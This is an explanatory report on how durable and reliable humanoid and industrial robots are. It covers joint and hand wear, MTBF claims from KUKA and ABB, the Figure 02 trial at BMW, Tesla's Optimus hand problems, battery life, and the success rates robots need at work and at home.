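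Buyers want a robot that replaces several shifts of workers to run 20 hours a day. Most of today's humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while shifts last 8 to 12 hours. McKinsey suggests batteries that workers can swap within minutes, or fast charging during breaks. Until one of these works well, short battery life will keep humanoids from running long enough to overwork their joints.

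| Use | Hours a year | Time to reach 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Car, one hour a day | 365 | 13.7 years |
| Humanoid, one four-hour charge a day | 1,460 | 3.4 years |
| Robot, one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year | 2,000 | 2.5 years |
| Robot, 20 hours every day | 7,300 | 8 months |

A taxi that covers 300,000 miles at a city speed of 15 miles an hour runs for 20,000 hours, four times as long as the average private car. It needs regular service and many replacement parts to last that long, but it suggests that carmakers can build cars that run for more than the 5,000 hours most owners need.

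Running hours also differ between car parts. The engine or main motor runs whenever the car moves, but a window motor rarely runs. At 100 seconds a day, it would run for about 130 hours in 13 years. A robot's elbow motor in constant use would pass that in a week. The label "car-grade" is therefore of little use in judging a motor unless one knows which job it did in the car.

Chip aging, by contrast, depends strongly on heat. Engineers commonly estimate it with the Arrhenius equation, which describes how much faster a chemical process runs when it is hotter. With a typical value for chips (an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts), 1,000 hours at 125°C age a chip as much as 8,600 hours at 87°C or 78,000 hours at 55°C. A robot that works 20 hours a day would reach those totals in about 14 months at 87°C and nearly 11 years at 55°C.

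A chip that passes the test can last much longer than the test covers, so 14 months is not an estimate of when it will fail. But the calculation shows that a robot maker can get a long life from car-grade chips by keeping the electronics cool, although cooling helps gears much less.

### Is a robot's life harder than a car's?

Hours are only one part of the comparison, and most factory and warehouse robots work in milder conditions than cars. A car has to start in winter, stand in the summer sun and survive rain, road salt and potholes, while most of these robots work indoors at a fairly steady temperature. The German robot maker KUKA, for instance, specifies one of its large arms for 0 to 55°C (Bildl, 2018, *New KR QUANTEC*), a much narrower range than a car needs.

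Factory robots can also be easier to maintain than cars. A factory has technicians who know where the robots are and can service them on a schedule, while many car owners wait until a warning light comes on. *Data-based robot maintenance*, from the Swiss robot maker ABB, says that arms are conventionally serviced once a year or after 20,000 working hours. ABB now recommends adjusting this schedule to how hard each arm has worked, which it can read from the robot's data. ABB has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells service contracts and software, but the argument makes sense, since two identical arms may carry very different loads.

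Walking is hard on a robot's joints. Firgelli's *Humanoid Robot Actuators* estimates that a humanoid takes about 5,000 steps an hour, and that each step sends a shock of two to three times the robot's weight through the leg actuators. At 20 hours a day, that would be 25 million steps in 250 days. A robot that mostly stands at a workbench takes far fewer steps, and a wheeled robot takes none, which is one reason a maker may prefer wheels.

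The shock of a footstep arrives in under a thousandth of a second, too fast for the robot's sensors and software to react. The joint therefore has to give way mechanically, letting the foot push the motor backwards a little so the gears don't take the full blow. Engineers call such a joint back-drivable. A gearbox with a high reduction ratio lets a small motor lift a heavy load, but it usually makes the joint harder to push back, so designers have to trade strength and low weight against resistance to shock.

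Cars face less of this trade-off. Their tires and suspension absorb most of the shock, and an extra kilogram in a wheel hub matters less than one in a robot's wrist, where the elbow, shoulder, waist and legs all have to carry it.

A robot's work is also less predictable than a car's. Carmakers know roughly how people drive from decades of data. HBK (2026), which makes test equipment, points out that robots rarely have uniform duty cycles because the loads change with the task, the site and the people nearby. HBK adds that faults spread from one part to another, so worn gears can make a joint less precise, the software may then correct harder, and the motor may run hotter. This makes it hard to test whether a robot will last before anyone knows what work it will do. HBK has a commercial interest in more testing, but the problem is real, especially for a general-purpose robot whose maker advertises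 that it can do anything.

Suppliers have also made car parts in enormous numbers for decades, and robot makers can use some of that experience. According to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, a humanoid's motors, power electronics, magnets, precision bearings, batteries and computers overlap with those of an electric car. No comparably large industry makes force and touch sensors.

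The overlap should help robot makers most with consistency, because a supplier that makes a million good bearings can make another hundred thousand. But the overlap alone doesn't make bearings last longer. A robot maker that needs a longer life has to ask its supplier for a bearing that runs for more hours than a carmaker needs, and probably pay for a larger or better part.

### How long do factory arms last?

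Industrial arms are a better guide than cars to reliability over long hours, because many of them already work two or three shifts. KUKA's *Our champion goes digital* and *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021) give its large KR QUANTEC arm a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 400,000 hours. ABB's *IRB 6700* brochure gives the same figure for a rival arm, which ABB has since replaced with newer models.

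The 400,000-hour figure means that if 100 arms in their useful life each work 6,000 hours in a year, one or two of them will break down. No one expects a single arm to last that long, which would be about 46 years of nonstop running.

Manufacturers' maintenance advice shows how MTBF differs from service life. Svanström (2013), a product manager at ABB, says the IRB 6700 needs an inspection or overhaul after eight years of three-shift operation. At 6,000 hours a year, that is 48,000 hours, about an eighth of the published MTBF.

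ABB's manuals for older arms give expected component lives of 20,000 or 40,000 hours. These figures assume a particular work cycle, and any other cycle will change them, according to ABB's *Expected component life* (2018). ABB's *Expected component life* (2020) lists other conditions that shorten component life: heat, chemicals, and tasks that turn the base a great deal or keep bending the arm backwards.

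An arm that runs 20 hours a day for five years works 36,500 hours, near the upper end of this range and more than seven times the working life of a typical car. Arms last this long because they are maintained regularly. In AutomationDirect's *I Robot, You Maintain*, Jason Tsai of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc says a typical robot is designed to last more than ten years with proper maintenance. He lists cables, sensors, drive parts, electronics, calibration and grease among the things that need attention.

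### Where do the published figures come from?

Nobody runs one arm for 400,000 hours to see when it breaks. ABB describes its figure as calculated, and KUKA gives its figure without a method. In 2018, before KUKA sold the new arm, Bildl's technical data listed the MTBF as "t.d.b.", presumably "to be determined". According to Bildl's slides, the improved figure applies to the robot's mechanics, cables and hoses, so it leaves out the control cabinet and any tool the customer attaches.

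One way manufacturers arrive at an MTBF is a life test, in which they run many units at once under more than normal stress. In an example from Siemens' *MTBF Methods* (2015), 100 units all survive a month of 730 hours, which gives an MTBF of 73,000 hours. Because no unit has run for longer than a month, the test can't reveal wear that would normally start after a year, unless the extra stress makes it appear within the month.

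The result is also less certain than it looks. If the true MTBF were only about 24,000 hours under the test conditions, there would still be a 5% chance that all 100 units survived the month.

MTBF can also be estimated from customer returns. Kollmorgen, an American maker of motors and drives, divides returned units by units shipped and calculates an MTBF from that share, according to its *Mean Time Between Failure AKD AKM Gen 1*. For example, if 2% of motors came back in a year of 6,000 working hours, the MTBF would be about 297,000 hours. Kollmorgen calls this a rough calculation. The MTBF would be too high if customers threw broken motors away or ran them for fewer hours than assumed, and too low if they returned motors that still worked.

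Real failure records can be good evidence of reliability for an arm with many units in use. A thousand arms working 6,000 hours a year each add up to six million hours, so an MTBF of 400,000 hours would mean about 15 failures a year. A humanoid maker with a few dozen robots at work would need several years to produce a comparable number, unless its robots failed often.

Repair times call for the same caution. KUKA gives a mean repair time of 0.25 hours for its arm and a technical availability of 99.999%. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a technician who already has the right part, but it can't include an overnight wait for a gearbox.

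### What happens on the factory floor?

*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) contrasts makers' claims of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures with data from more than 400 factories. The data cover robot cells, each consisting of a robot and its conveyors, sensors, tools and safety equipment. On average, a cell stopped every 87 minutes and was down 12% of the time. The availability formula gives an average stop of about 12 minutes.

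About 80% of the trouble came from something other than the robot, such as a conveyor, a faulty sensor or a paint gun. Of the remaining 20%, about a quarter involved a broken robot, and 45% involved a robot that could no longer reach its correct position, often because someone or something had bumped the equipment.

Sickler ran a company that sells monitoring software for robot cells, and his numbers are hard to reconcile with the makers' claims. By his figures, robots are broken for a quarter of a fifth of 12% of the time, or 0.6%. If a repair takes one to three hours, as Sickler suggests, each robot would break every 170 to 500 hours, which no factory would tolerate for long. His count of broken robots probably includes small faults that a maker would not count as a failure of the arm.

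The main finding is still plausible because failure rates add up. An arm with an MTBF of 400,000 hours can work in a cell that stops several times a shift. A humanoid carries some of the equipment found in such a cell in its own body, including grippers, cameras and power supply, and it still depends on the shelves, boxes and machines around it.

The arm makers' numbers also give a target for humanoids. KUKA's arm has six axes. If each axis had an equal share of the failures and nothing else failed, the MTBF per axis would be 2.4 million hours. A robot with 40 such joints would have an MTBF of 60,000 hours, six times the 10,000-hour target in the earlier example.

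Engineers already know how to build very reliable joints, but those joints are heavy. One version of the KUKA arm weighs 1,100 kilograms to handle a 210-kilogram load, and it stands on a fixed base. A humanoid has to carry its own joints, and a one-ton humanoid would be impractical in a warehouse. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, concludes that the actuators, gears, batteries and sensors now available for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life.

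## How well do robot bodies hold up at work?

Companies that send humanoids to factories rarely publish how often the robots break down. The most detailed public account is Figure AI's own report, *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, on its use of Figure 02 humanoids in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

### The Figure 02 trial at BMW

The robots' only job was to move sheet-metal parts from racks or bins to a welding fixture, a frame that holds the pieces while ordinary factory arms weld them together. In each cycle, the robot had about two seconds to place three parts to within 5 millimeters.

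Figure set three targets:

- A full cycle should take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading.
- The robot should load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of the cycles in a shift.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset the robot during a shift.

Figure doesn't report how often the robots met these targets.

The deployment lasted 11 months, including testing, and the robots ran daily for about six months. They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 BMW X3 cars.

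These totals give some idea of how hard the robots worked. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, or one per car. Those cycles would take 700 hours at the target speed, but the robots ran for 1,250. Either the average cycle took about 150 seconds, or the robots spent over two-fifths of their running time on something else, such as waiting for the line, and waiting causes little joint wear.

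The work was also fairly easy on their legs. Figure estimates that the robots took 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles. That is about 960 steps an hour, a fifth of the rate Firgelli assumes for a walking humanoid.

### Why the forearm failed

Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm fits three joints into a narrow space and is hard to cool. In Figure 02 it also held a small circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. According to Heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, which relies on Figure's information, heat put considerable stress on the forearm.

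Figure changed the design for its next model, Figure 03. It removed the circuit board and the cables that moved with the wrist, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. This leaves fewer parts that can fail and simplifies cooling.

Figure could not have changed the forearm with a software update. The company retired all its Figure 02 robots when the new model came out, so no one will learn how that design holds up after 5,000 or 10,000 hours. Figure 03 should have a better forearm, but it starts with no working record.

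### What can 1,250 hours show?

Figure gives no failure count or mean time between failures (MTBF), but it names a most frequent failure point, so there were probably at least two failures. The table shows what different counts would imply if the failure rate stayed constant. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Failures in 1,250 hours | Estimated MTBF | Plausible range | One breakdown per robot, on ten-hour shifts |
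|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 hours | 170 to 5,200 hours | every 12 weeks |
| 5 | 250 hours | 110 to 770 hours | every 5 weeks |
| 10 | 125 hours | 70 to 260 hours | every 2 to 3 weeks |

Even with only two failures, the whole range lies below the earlier target of 10,000 hours. The trial does show that a humanoid can do a real factory job for months without constant breakdowns, for which there was little public evidence before 2025.

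The trial is much less informative about wear. A robot on ten-hour shifts for 25 weeks works 1,250 hours, so the trial's total is consistent with a single workstation, perhaps with several robots taking turns. Figure mentions "robots" but doesn't say how many. If three shared the work equally, each ran for about 420 hours, less than a tenth of the 5,000 hours a typical car runs in its life.

In the earlier example of a robot with 40 gearboxes, the chance that at least one wears out is 46% within 5,000 hours but only about 1% within 1,250 hours. A 1,250-hour trial would therefore almost certainly not reveal this risk of wear.

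BMW, which has presumably seen more of the failure record than Figure published, has since widened its humanoid tests at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Figure 03 now does a harder job at Spartanburg, picking parts in the right order for the assembly line and pulling a heavy cart, according to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW*. Figure hasn't published reliability numbers for this job.

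Auto24's *Гуманоиды не вывозят* reports that welding sparks, moving shadows and glare from metal interfere with robots' cameras, and that BMW ran into this in its tests with Figure. The Ukrainian article relies on a Hungarian report about an analysis in Nikkei Asia, so the account is third-hand, but welding stations do produce sparks and glare.

### Tesla's trouble with Optimus

Tesla mass-produces cars, delivering about 486,500 in the third quarter of 2026, but it still can't make its Optimus robot durable enough to sell.

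Elon Musk said on Tesla's October earnings call that the company still had to solve its Optimus robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Reliability includes making sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. A Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware, along with custom gears that still raise reliability concerns. Musk expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027.

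Tesla's target is modest if it only rules out robots that fail within a month, though Musk didn't say that today's robots last only that long. A month is 600 hours of work at 20 hours a day, or about 175 hours in single eight-hour shifts. Musk's forecasts for Optimus are usually optimistic, so an admission like this is more credible than his promises.

Problems with the hands have delayed Tesla's Optimus robot for at least a year. In March 2025 Musk wanted to build 5,000 robots that year, but by October Tesla had given up this goal because of the hand problems, according to Heise's *Optimus Bot*. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) reports that Tesla paused assembly and was left with a stock of partly built robots.

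Tesla also patented a hand with 25 actuators and then dropped it. In April 2026 Musk said the design "ultimately didn't work", according to Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed* (2026). Teslarati speculates in *Tesla is stumped on how to engineer this Optimus part* that the joints may not have survived repeated stress.

In September, The Information reported that Tesla was still struggling to assemble the hands of its Optimus robot reliably and make them last (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). According to the same report, parts arrived misaligned on the assembly line and suppliers couldn't keep up quality at higher volumes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Tesla uses most of the robots itself, for testing, training and data collection. It plans to sell a different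 version, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

The rest of the robot seems to be in better shape. According to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, Tesla has largely settled the design of most electromechanical systems, except the hand. Tesla's suppliers and factories know how to make motors, batteries and power electronics for cars, but cars have no part similar to a hand.

### Why are hands the hardest part?

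Most of a humanoid's joints are in its hands. 1X's home robot NEO has 75 degrees of freedom, 44 of them in its two hands, according to specifications on the repair site iFixit. If all joints were equally reliable, the hands would account for 59% of joint failures. Their share is probably higher, because finger joints are smaller and touch things all day.

The joints in a robot's hand have to fit into a very small space. A motor's turning force rises roughly in line with the electric current, while the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so a grip that is twice as strong produces about four times as much heat. A finger-sized motor has little metal to absorb the heat and little surface to give it off. Waterproof hands are even harder to cool because no air can flow through them.

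Designers can put small motors in the palm and fingers and use gears to multiply their force. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes gear ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 as common. At these ratios a finger is hard to push back, so its tiny gear teeth take the impact when something hits it.

The alternative is to put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, thin cables that run through the wrist. An earlier Optimus hand worked this way, with all its actuators in the forearm, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*. This leaves more room for the motors, but it crowds the forearm, the part that failed most often at BMW.

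Tendons also wear out. A tendon bends every time it passes around a pulley, and its fibers rub against each other until some break. It may also stretch, so the same turn of the motor no longer moves the finger to the same place.

iFixit lists a life of two million cycles for NEO's tendon drive at normal load and 100,000 cycles at three times that load. Tripling the load therefore shortens the life twentyfold. A robot that grips something ten times a minute would reach two million cycles in about 3,300 hours, or five and a half months at 20 hours a day. If every grip were at peak load, the drive would last eight days. Real work would fall somewhere in between, and a robot that lifts heavy boxes all day would be nearer the short end.

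The surface of the hand also wears out. Fingers need a soft covering to hold delicate objects and protect the touch sensors underneath, but soft materials wear away. Musk pointed out on the October call that robots can't heal the way human skin does. Tesla is therefore developing a "sensing glove" with built-in touch sensors that workers can quickly replace when it wears out, according to Tangermann. Replacement gloves would then be a regular supply cost, like tires on a car.

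The Chinese carmaker XPeng has tested its humanoid robots in factories. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that the robots wore out quickly when they tightened screws and that a single hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years, according to gmt8press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). Auto24 reports that XPeng spent more than a year on factory trials, found the robot uneconomical in its current form and saw its mechanical fingers wear out very quickly.

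Many factories can avoid the problem by using ordinary arms, whose grippers often have only one or two moving parts and are much easier to make durable. Chen Chao, co-founder of an AI company, argues in the Auto24 article that instead of teaching a humanoid to grasp a round knob, a factory can change the part so that a simple gripper can hold it. This works well in a factory that makes the same product for years, but badly in homes, where nobody will redesign the doorknobs and cups.

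### Are the newest hands nearly as reliable as human ones?

1X thinks it has largely solved the problem. In July 2026 it introduced a tendon-driven hand with 25 degrees of freedom, including three at the wrist, and claimed "near human-level dexterity, strength, safety, and reliability". It says that with these hands, data is the only remaining barrier to what its robots can do.

The design of 1X's hand addresses several causes of wear. The motors sit in the forearm, and the gear ratios are only about 5:1 to 15:1, so a blow can push the finger back and turn the motor instead of breaking a gear. 1X's videos show the fingers yielding to a hammer and a closing drawer. The hand is waterproof, so the robot can wash it.

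1X also reports that, in endurance tests, finger assemblies went through millions of cycles and wrist joints lasted well beyond two million under high loads. At ten movements a minute, two million cycles again take about 3,300 hours. That is good for a robot hand and far longer than the month Musk mentioned, but human hands work for decades.

1X doesn't say how many hands it tested, how many failed, or how long the skin and touch sensors last. A test rig usually repeats the same movement, while a hand in a kitchen meets grit, hot pans, sharp edges and drawers that jam. humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* labels the specifications as the manufacturer's own, and eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* notes that 1X still has to show the same performance outside controlled demonstrations.

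Quick part replacement may matter more than a human-like lifespan. iFixit lists a one-day service replacement for NEO's tendon drive. A robot that needed this replacement every 3,300 hours would be available about 99% of the time. That would require a cheap part, a nearby technician and a robot that can detect wear before it drops something.

1X had made hundreds of these hands by July and says it can make 10,000 this year. If a few thousand spend a year in people's homes, their replacement rate will be much better evidence of durability than any test-rig result.

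### How long can a robot work on one battery?

NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts four hours, according to iFixit's listing, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average. Quick charging takes six minutes for each hour of running. If the robot can sustain this cycle, it can work 60 of every 66 minutes, or almost 22 hours a day.

A larger battery is a poor way to extend a walking robot's running time. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, of which the battery makes up about 4, assuming a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Doubling the battery would make the robot about 14% heavier, so its legs would have to carry more and its running time would less than double.

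Batteries wear out too. A lithium-ion battery often loses about a fifth of its capacity after roughly 1,000 full charges, though the number varies a lot between battery types. A robot that works 22 hours a day and runs for four hours per charge uses five and a half charges a day, so it would reach 1,000 in about six months. Fast charging can wear the battery out even sooner because it heats the cells.

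UBTECH's Walker S2, a humanoid for factories, can swap its own battery, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. It can keep working while its other battery charges slowly. The customer has to buy spare batteries and find space for a charging station, which makes installation more work.

A robot running 20 hours a day in this way would exceed the BMW trial's total running time in about two months.

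### What other trials show

Other makers have published shorter tests. In July 2025 AgiBot livestreamed its A2-W robots, which have arms but move on wheels, working in a car parts factory for three hours. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025), they completed "two full logistics shifts" and moved more than 800 boxes in each. Two shifts in three hours would average 90 minutes each, much shorter than a normal factory shift.

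AgiBot's later tests were longer. eWeek mentions a six-day livestream from a working production line. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026), relying on a newsletter's report, says AgiBot had six humanoids work for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store in November 2026. Four finished, and together the robots handled 1,730 tasks. Of the other two, one couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop, and the other couldn't stock shelves. Both failures were of the AI rather than the body, and Neely mentions no mechanical breakdown.

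In the same week, Xiaomi had two humanoids sort parts in a factory for eight hours and reported no malfunctions. It declined to say how many parts they sorted, so they may have worked slowly.

Short tests provide little evidence of reliability, even when nothing breaks. If a group of robots works without a breakdown, one can be 95% confident only that the MTBF is more than a third of their combined hours. Xiaomi's two robots worked 16 hours between them, which supports an MTBF of more than about five hours. Six robots that each worked 24 hours would support an MTBF of more than about 48 hours.

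Athletic feats are even weaker evidence of how well robots hold up at work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Tiangong robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026). A racing robot only has to last until the finish line, and its team can repair it between heats. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024, but its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there still do only simple assembly and are less efficient than people.

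American makers have shared little more. Agility Robotics' Digit humanoid carries containers in warehouses, but neither Agility nor its rivals Apptronik and Boston Dynamics seem to have published a mean time between failures (MTBF) for their humanoids. They may be keeping good numbers private for commercial reasons, but a maker with an excellent record would have a strong motive to advertise it, as KUKA and ABB do for their arms.

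The market for repairs suggests that breakdowns are common enough to matter. A Japanese company has developed an "ambulance" that goes to broken humanoids and repairs them on the spot (James, 2026, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*). On-site repair can make up for much of a robot's unreliability. A robot that averages 250 hours between failures is available 64% of the time if each breakdown stops it for a week of 20-hour days, and 98% of the time if a technician gets it working again within four hours.

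### How breakdowns slow down the AI

A broken robot also collects no training data. Tesla gets driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. According to Lambert, the company therefore plans an "Optimus Academy", where 10,000 to 20,000 newly built robots would practice tasks.

Suppose Tesla has 10,000 robots that practice for 20 hours a day when they are working. Each breaks down once every 250 hours of practice on average and is then out of service for a week. About 64% of the robots would be working at any time, so together they would collect as much data as 6,400 robots that never broke down. Tesla would have to repair more than 500 robots a day.

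Practice may also wear a robot out faster than routine work, because a robot that is still learning drops things, grips too hard and bumps into objects. 1X describes touch as a way of learning by experiment, in which the hand probes objects millions of times, and says that "probing is contact and contact is wear". This is one reason it wants durable hands even before it has many customers.

Wear can make training data less useful. If a tendon stretches, the same command moves the finger to a slightly different position, and a model trained on unworn hands has to adapt. NEO continuously recalibrates itself with AI, according to iFixit's listing. Redesigning the hand is more disruptive, because recordings from a hand with different joints are probably less useful for training the new one. Tesla has changed its robot hand more than once.

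Developers can get around part of this problem by training on videos of people, as Dyna did with DYNA-2, because filming people doesn't wear out robots. But video doesn't record how hard a person grips, and developers still need working robots to adapt and test the model.

Tesla's plan could also produce the failure records that humanoid makers lack. Ten thousand robots would pass 1,250 combined working hours in under eight minutes, and within a week Tesla would have a good estimate of how often they break down at random. Tesla would still need months to learn when gears and tendons wear out, because wear depends on how long each robot has worked.

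## How often must a robot succeed at its task?

A robot can fail at its task even when all its hardware works, as two of AgiBot's humanoids did in the Shanghai shop. Other robots drop things, put them in the wrong place or pick up the wrong part. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that a robot completes correctly without help. How high it has to be depends on the consequences of a failure.

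### What does an error cost?

A good letter drafted by a chatbot might save the user ten minutes, while a bad one might take a minute to read and throw away. At those rates, the user saves time overall if more than one draft in eleven, or about 9%, is good. A bad draft also does no damage, and the user can ask for another at once.

The general rule is that an assistant saves time if

success rate > c / (c + v)

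where v is the time saved by a success and c is the time lost by a failure.

Suppose a robot moves parts that would each take a worker 48 seconds to move. When the robot fails, a worker needs five minutes to walk over, clear up and restart it. This robot saves labor only if it succeeds more than 86% of the time. If each failure also stops a production line and leaves 20 people idle for those five minutes, the threshold rises to 99.2%. At these thresholds the robot only breaks even on labor, and its owner still has to pay for the machine.

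Chatbot errors can be serious too. A user who believes a wrong answer about a medicine may be harmed, and an AI agent with access to a company's files can delete the wrong ones. But software can often work on a copy, and people can restore an old version of a file, while a glass that a robot drops stays broken. Chatbot users are also present to check each answer, whereas a robot saves little labor if somebody has to watch it.

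Surgery is an extreme case because a single failure on a patient is unacceptable. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford trained a model on about 20 hours of video, and it then stitched tissue with a da Vinci surgical robot on its own. But surgeons still control every movement of the da Vinci robots that operate on patients, because of that risk. Ajay Kulkarni, who runs the software company Tiger Data, describes this case in Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*.

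### What does 99% mean over a working day?

Even a robot with a high success rate can fail often enough to cause frequent interruptions. The table assumes a robot that attempts 600 tasks in an eight-hour shift, one every 48 seconds. The last column is for a 50-step job with the same success rate at each step.

| Success rate | Failures in 600 tasks | Chance of a shift without failures | Chance of completing a 50-step job |
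|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | almost none | 0.5% |
| 95% | 30 | almost none | 8% |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.06, or one in about 17 shifts | 94% | 99.5% |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs a person's help every 80 minutes on average. For a 50-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.98% of the time.

The last column is too pessimistic for a robot that can notice a mistake and try again. If a robot that succeeds at 99% of steps noticed every failure and could repeat the step once, it would complete the 50-step job 99.5% of the time instead of 61%. If it noticed only 90% of its failures, it would complete the job about 95% of the time. Retrying works when a towel slips out of the gripper, but not when an egg breaks.

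Engineers often measure reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine requires eliminating 90% of the remaining failures. Over four months, Xiaomi cut its nut-inserting robot's failures to about a fifth. Getting from 98% to 99.9% would mean cutting them by another factor of 20.

Failures also become harder to find as the success rate rises. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds more than 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. For 99.9%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts, which take 40 hours at 48 seconds each. For 99.99%, the tester needs about 30,000, which take 400 hours. Every change to the model may require the tester to start again.

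### Which tasks can robots do reliably?

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, reviewed the abilities of autonomous robots in 2026. It left out robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, which excludes most industrial robots. For each of 14 tasks, it assessed the best robot of any shape on reliability, speed, cost and what it calls transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. It then sorted the tasks into five classes.

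| Class | What robots have shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled conditions | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
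| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Taking a person through a large building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, working underwater |

All three navigation tasks, which mainly require a robot to get from one place to another, are in commercial or pilot use. Warehouse picking is the only one of the 11 object-handling tasks to have reached that stage.

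Epoch AI explains the difference by how much error each kind of task allows. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimeters off course without harm, but a robot reaching for a glass can't. The first robot tries to avoid touching things, so it doesn't have to control how hard it presses. Developers can also train it more easily in simulation, because simulators reproduce movement through space better than contact.

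Stopping is usually an acceptable way to fail for a robot that only moves around. Boston Dynamics has several thousand Spot robots inspecting sites such as factories and oil platforms, and Kulkarni reports that when conditions got worse, Spot stopped, recorded the obstruction and called a person. Stopping can still cause problems, and Epoch AI notes that wheeled delivery robots occasionally get stuck in the middle of a road. The problem can be worse when a robot is handling objects, for example if it gives up halfway through frying an egg.

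Warehouse picking is the exception among handling tasks because companies can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items in and out of storage compartments. It handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and perhaps 99.9%.

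These are estimates from interviews, but Kulkarni writes that no robot can yet pick a warehouse's entire range of products well enough to replace a human picker. Both can be true, because a robot may succeed with 99% of the items it attempts while the warehouse sends the most awkward items to people. That is a sensible way to use a robot, but a high success rate can then depend on which items the robot is given.

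Factories can do the same. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims a success rate of 99% at human speed, according to Epoch AI. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which are usually very difficult for robots to handle. CATL makes the packs, so it can present them to the robot in the same way every time.

### Folding laundry

Success rates in laundry fall quickly as the work becomes more varied. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that develops robot foundation models, reports success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. On a set of difficult household tasks known as the Robot Olympics, including unlocking a door with a key, its robots averaged about 52%. The company had collected less than nine hours of training data for most of these tasks, which may partly explain low scores.

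Dyna Robotics has stronger evidence from regular work, though with simpler items. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help and succeeded 99.4% of the time. With only about five failures, the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 98.6% to 99.8%.

The napkin run also shows that a failure need not stop the work, since about five napkins came out badly and nobody had to step in. At the Sacramento laundry, 99% of Dyna's 200,000 towels passed the quality check, according to Epoch AI. That leaves about 2,000 rejects in three months, or 22 a day, and a worker could refold a day's rejects in a few minutes. A 99% success rate is therefore good enough for towels, though it might be too low for an assembly line.

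The laundry handles large numbers of similar towels for ten business clients. Household laundry is more varied and includes fitted sheets, children's socks and inside-out shirts. A Physical Intelligence robot takes about 20 times as long as a person to fold an inside-out shirt. The company's robots have folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home they had never seen, so the skill can transfer to new settings. Dyna's robots have also folded in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall.

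Epoch AI considers transfer the main obstacle to using robots more widely, and speed a smaller one. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day, and few people mind if a robot takes all afternoon to do the laundry. Poor transfer is harder to get around. A success rate describes a robot's performance on particular objects in a particular place, so a buyer with different objects can't assume the same rate.

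### How high must the success rate be at home?

Epoch AI estimates that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could open up a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. The 90% threshold is plausible for laundry because a badly folded shirt does almost no harm.

Some families might accept a robot that handles dishes successfully 99% of the time. In a household that uses 30 dishes a day, it would fail about 110 times a year. If one failure in ten broke a dish, it would break about 11 dishes a year, while a robot that succeeded 90% of the time would break about 110.

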